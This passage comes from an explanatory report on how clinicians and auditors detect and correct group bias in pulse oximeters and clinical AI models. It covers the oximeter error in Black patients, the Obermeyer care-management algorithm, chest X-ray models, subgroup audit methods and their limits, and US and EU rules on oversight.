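It is less clear whether the doctors recognised a group error before they analysed the records. The Salem Reporter's account connects the mismatches with darker skin from the start, but it was written in hindsight. In the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Black People Are Three Times More Likely to Experience Pulse Oximeter Errors*, the researchers write that their personal experiences during the pandemic guided the findings. Yet Sjoding told Malcom that the results "really surprised all of us", and that he began to rethink how he managed his patients the day after he first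 ran the analysis. He had already seen the mismatches by then, so the count seems to have changed his practice more than the individual cases did.

Chance makes such a pattern hard to see without counting. Suppose a doctor checks 20 reassuring oximeter readings from Black patients and 20 from white patients against blood tests. At the Michigan rates, the doctor would expect to find two or three cases of low oxygen that the oximeter missed among the Black patients and about one among the white patients. But roughly a quarter of doctors who did this would find at least as many missed cases among the white patients as among the Black patients.

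The error was also reported long before the pandemic. According to Made For Us, a podcast that featured Sjoding, the first reports date to the 1990s. A paper in an anaesthesia journal described the error again in 2005, but Sjoding told Malcom that doctors did not think the findings important enough to change practice. Meanwhile, doctors and nurses used the device thousands of times a day. The second set of records came from 2014 and 2015, so the data needed to demonstrate the error had existed for about five years before Sjoding's team made the comparison.

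Clinicians can also work around a faulty reading without finding out which patients it affects. At a hospital in Sandusky, Michigan, doctors began attaching the clip to the ear instead of the finger to get better readings, according to Bridge Michigan. This may have helped individual patients, but it produced no comparison between groups.

Even after the study, doctors could only partly correct the error. They can order more blood tests, but a single test does not show how far to trust later oximeter readings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry* examined general hospital patients treated in the US veterans' health system between 2013 and 2019. When a patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood test, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring for white patients but less so for Black patients. A lasting correction depends on the manufacturers. The FDA acknowledged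 the problem in 2021 and convened an advisory panel on it in 2022.

A clinician using a belief display has no equivalent of the blood test, because no instrument measures the correct probability of disease.

### A laboratory scientist's account

An account from a British hospital is closer to what ACTMED's developers have in mind, because a user connected an AI system's errors with a group. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one NHS trust in the West Midlands for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. A biomedical scientist told them, "We discovered the AI under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations". The laboratory staff then had to double-check everything.

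The staff in this account did all three tasks: they noticed errors, attributed them to a group and corrected them by checking the AI's work. They probably also had a second measurement, since people who work with blood cells can examine the same cells themselves.

But the account is only a few sentences long, and it leaves out which AI system was used, how many samples the staff compared, how they knew the patients' ethnicity, and whether anybody confirmed the pattern. It is evidence that a user can come to believe an AI system is biased against a group and will act on that belief. It cannot show that the belief was right, because a laboratory that wrongly suspected bias after a few bad samples could have given the same account. It also cannot show how often other users miss such errors.

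Other participants described similar problems. Staff said that voice-triage tools, which assess how urgently callers need care, under-flagged patients with strong regional accents. An AI developer recalled a system that had favoured elderly patients until the team retrained it on balanced data, and warned that the bias could return. Sixteen participants raised misleading recommendations for minority groups as a concern, but this count does not separate those who had seen such a recommendation from those who were worried about the possibility. (The paper gives the sixteen as 67%, which would fit 24 people rather than 40.)

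An administrator at the trust said that the hospital logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow or override it, then investigates consistent errors. If the log also recorded patients' age, sex and ethnicity, the hospital could check whether staff overrode the AI more often for some groups. A high override rate for one group would not prove that the AI was wrong, since the staff might be biased, but it would give the hospital a reason to investigate that group's cases. Clinicians at the trust were concerned that these logs were not used in its process for investigating serious incidents.

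### An algorithm that doctors barely corrected

In another case, doctors had the chance to correct a biased algorithm over several years. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

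The software used insurance claims to predict how much patients' care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. The software did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

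This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why Black patients receive less care, including poverty, distance from clinics, discrimination and distrust of the health system. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

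The software selected patients automatically only if their scores were in the top 3%. For other patients in roughly the upper half, it referred the decision to their primary care doctors, who also received information from the patients' medical records and insurance claims. The doctors could therefore have enrolled patients who were sicker than their scores implied. The table compares the patients who joined the programme with those whom other methods would have chosen:

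| Method of selection | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Most predicted illnesses among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Most predicted illnesses overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment was less than one percentage point above random choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have added more than eight points. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

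This is some of the best evidence on correction in practice, but it does not show whether the doctors noticed the errors. Nobody asked them, and enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended. A doctor may well have thought a particular patient was sicker than the score suggested. The doctors could not correct the scores of patients in the lower half, because the software screened them out before a doctor considered them.

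In the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer, who also works as an emergency doctor, explains that the team's investigation began with doubts about the software's design, not with a suspicious patient case. The software predicted cost, which seemed a poor choice because hospitals wanted to know who would become ill. The team could test this because it had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely obtain. The team published its results about four years after the date of the latest records.

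A belief display would probably not have exposed this error, because the changes in score it showed for each insurance claim would have been about right for predicting cost. Telling doctors clearly that the score predicted spending might have helped them more.

Obermeyer gives another example in which a display might help. Having no relatives with breast cancer normally lowers a woman's estimated risk. But if her family had little access to health care, some relatives may have had cancer that nobody diagnosed. The lack of a family history is therefore weaker evidence for many Black women than for white women. If a display showed the same large drop in risk for both groups, a doctor who knew this could object to the weight the model gave the finding.

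Correcting the cost algorithm required changing the model. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

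### Chest X-ray models before clinical use

No clinicians were using the chest X-ray models when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the under-diagnosis described earlier. They trained the models themselves on public collections with a total of 707,626 images, then tested them on images they had held back. This let them find the errors before the models could harm any patients.

They could also examine combinations of characteristics. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. A radiologist might see too few patients in such a group to notice the difference, and would have to remember the model's errors by both sex and ethnicity.

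The audit also showed how experience could mislead a doctor about which group the models serve worse. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured what share of the patients the models called healthy were actually ill. By this measure, the models often did better for women and younger patients because fewer of them were ill to begin with, even though the models missed a larger share of the disease in those groups.

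Here is an invented example. Among 1,000 younger patients, 100 are ill and the model misses 30 of them. Among 1,000 older patients, 400 are ill and it misses 80. If the model correctly clears 90% of the healthy people in both groups, these are the results:

| Measure | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ill patients the model misses | 30% | 20% |
| Patients the model calls healthy | 840 | 620 |
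| Share of those patients who are ill | 4% | 13% |

A doctor who followed up every patient the model had cleared would find far more missed diagnoses among the older ones. The doctor might conclude that the model served older patients worse, although an ill younger patient would be more likely to go undiagnosed. To see this, the doctor would need to know how many people in each group were ill, including those the model diagnosed correctly.

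### How a subgroup audit works

An auditor starts with patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data the developers did not use for training. The auditor divides them into groups, calculates the model's errors in each, and tests whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. With many groups, the auditor also has to adjust for the number of comparisons.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* begins with a conventional audit of this kind. The model looked for an enlarged heart in 22,281 chest X-rays:

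| Group | X-rays | Accuracy | Share of enlarged hearts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,281 | 87% | 47% |
| Men | 13,134 | 88% | 48% |
| Women | 9,127 | 87% | 46% |
| White patients | 12,635 | 87% | 43% |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 83% | 60% |

The model's performance hardly differed between men and women. It detected a larger share of enlarged hearts in Black patients than in white patients, but it was less accurate overall for Black patients because it also produced more false positives.

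To find groups that nobody had defined in advance, the researchers used a general-purpose image model to convert each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. An algorithm then grouped X-rays with similar appearances and predictions, producing 15 groups. The researchers checked which recorded characteristics were unusually common in each group.

The differences between these groups were much larger. In one group, where men and patients with a high body mass index were over-represented, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. It was still right about 89% of the time, because few of these patients had the condition.

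The model detected only 22% of enlarged hearts in another group, whose patients had no distinguishing characteristic in the records. A clinician could not recognise a patient from that group, even after learning that the group existed, but a computer could identify such patients from their images and refer them to a specialist.

The method produces part of these differences because it uses the model's predictions to form the groups. If an algorithm groups patients with high predicted risks together, the model will miss few cases among them and raise many false alarms, whatever else they have in common. In the most extreme group, the model found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the patients without one. The groups are therefore most useful when they lead investigators to a cause.

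In one case, many patients in a group on which the model performed poorly had pacemakers, which suggested that the model was relying on the pacemaker instead of heart size. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the condition) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on a small set of X-rays known to show pacemakers. The improvement was modest, but a clinician could not have achieved it by overriding individual predictions.

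### Comparing two models

An auditor can also look for groups in which two models perform differently. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, trained two kinds of model on the same intensive care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. The audit compared the models' AUCs in each of 158 groups and looked for differences clearly greater than 0.05. A model's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

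It found nine such groups, and eight of them consisted wholly or partly of patients with heart conditions. Both models underestimated the risk of death for the heart patients with the highest predicted risks. In the more accurate model's highest-risk tenth of heart patients, the average prediction was 45%, but 54% died. In the other model's highest-risk tenth, the average prediction was 25%, but 40% died.

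The blood test gave Sjoding an independent figure to compare with the one on the screen. A second model may not give clinicians one, because two models trained on the same records can share an error. When the models disagree, the comparison also does not show which one is wrong. Adu Bonsu therefore describes the method as an audit for the teams who oversee a hospital's models, not as a tool for use with individual patients.

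### Where audits fail

Audits soon have too few patients for reliable comparisons as groups get smaller. In Adu Bonsu's data from more than 250,000 admissions, 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for a reliable comparison, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. Of the nine groups, only heart patients as a whole had enough patients.

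Small groups can produce false alarms as well as missed errors. In simulations with 25 patients per group and no true difference between the models, the method still detected a difference 61% of the time. The rankings were also unstable. Groups with large disagreements in one half of the evaluation data were hardly more likely than others to rank high in the other half. An oximeter study with only 19 Black adults found no significant difference in accuracy by race, but the wider evidence reviewed in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* indicates that low oxygen missed by oximeters is probably more common in Black patients.

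An audit also depends on what hospitals record. For example, only one of the three chest X-ray collections included ethnicity or insurance. An algorithm that searches for hidden groups can find patients whom the usual categories miss, but explaining what those patients have in common still requires suitable records.

Whether an audit finds bias also depends on which outcome the auditor chooses. If Obermeyer and colleagues had checked the care-management scores only against later costs, they would have found almost no bias.

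Audits often come late because they require confirmed diagnoses and someone has to decide to compare subgroups. In *U-M research uncovers bias in medical devices, driving FDA action*, Sjoding told Vinson that his team could not have done its study without the university's investment in access to patient data. The team was fast because it had a suspicion that arose during patient care and the records to test it. Clinicians may be more useful for suggesting which groups to audit than for establishing subgroup bias themselves.

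A single audit by the developer may not be enough for every hospital. Adu Bonsu's index, which combines model disagreement with the risk of death, ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 across 145 hospitals. Some of this variation must be chance, because a hospital needed only 50 patients in the evaluation data to be included. Even so, the variation is a reason to repeat an audit locally.

### What the rules assume

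American and European rules divide responsibility for finding these errors differently. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support applies this condition, which depends on clinicians to do the review.

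A belief display could help a developer meet the requirement that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Such a review can help them notice an error in one patient, but it would not have revealed that oximeters misread oxygen more often in Black patients, or that the care-management scores understated their needs. FDA authorisation also does not guarantee that clinicians will have subgroup results to consult. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites a review in which fewer than 4% of authorised AI devices reported the race or ethnicity of patients, and fewer than 19% reported results or other information by age group.

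Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care. Under a 2024 federal rule implementing it, hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. But a hospital that started with the inputs might have checked the care-management algorithm for the wrong kind of bias, because the algorithm used age and sex but not race.

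The European Union's AI Act relies on developers as well as users. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Other articles require developers to examine their training data and monitor their systems after sale. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

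Subgroup audits could make this human oversight more realistic. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* proposes that when an audit finds a group for which a model performs badly, the system should refer patients in that group to a specialist. The specialist would then know that the model was unreliable for these patients without having to discover it case by case. But the referral would need careful wording, since Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more disease when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no AI.
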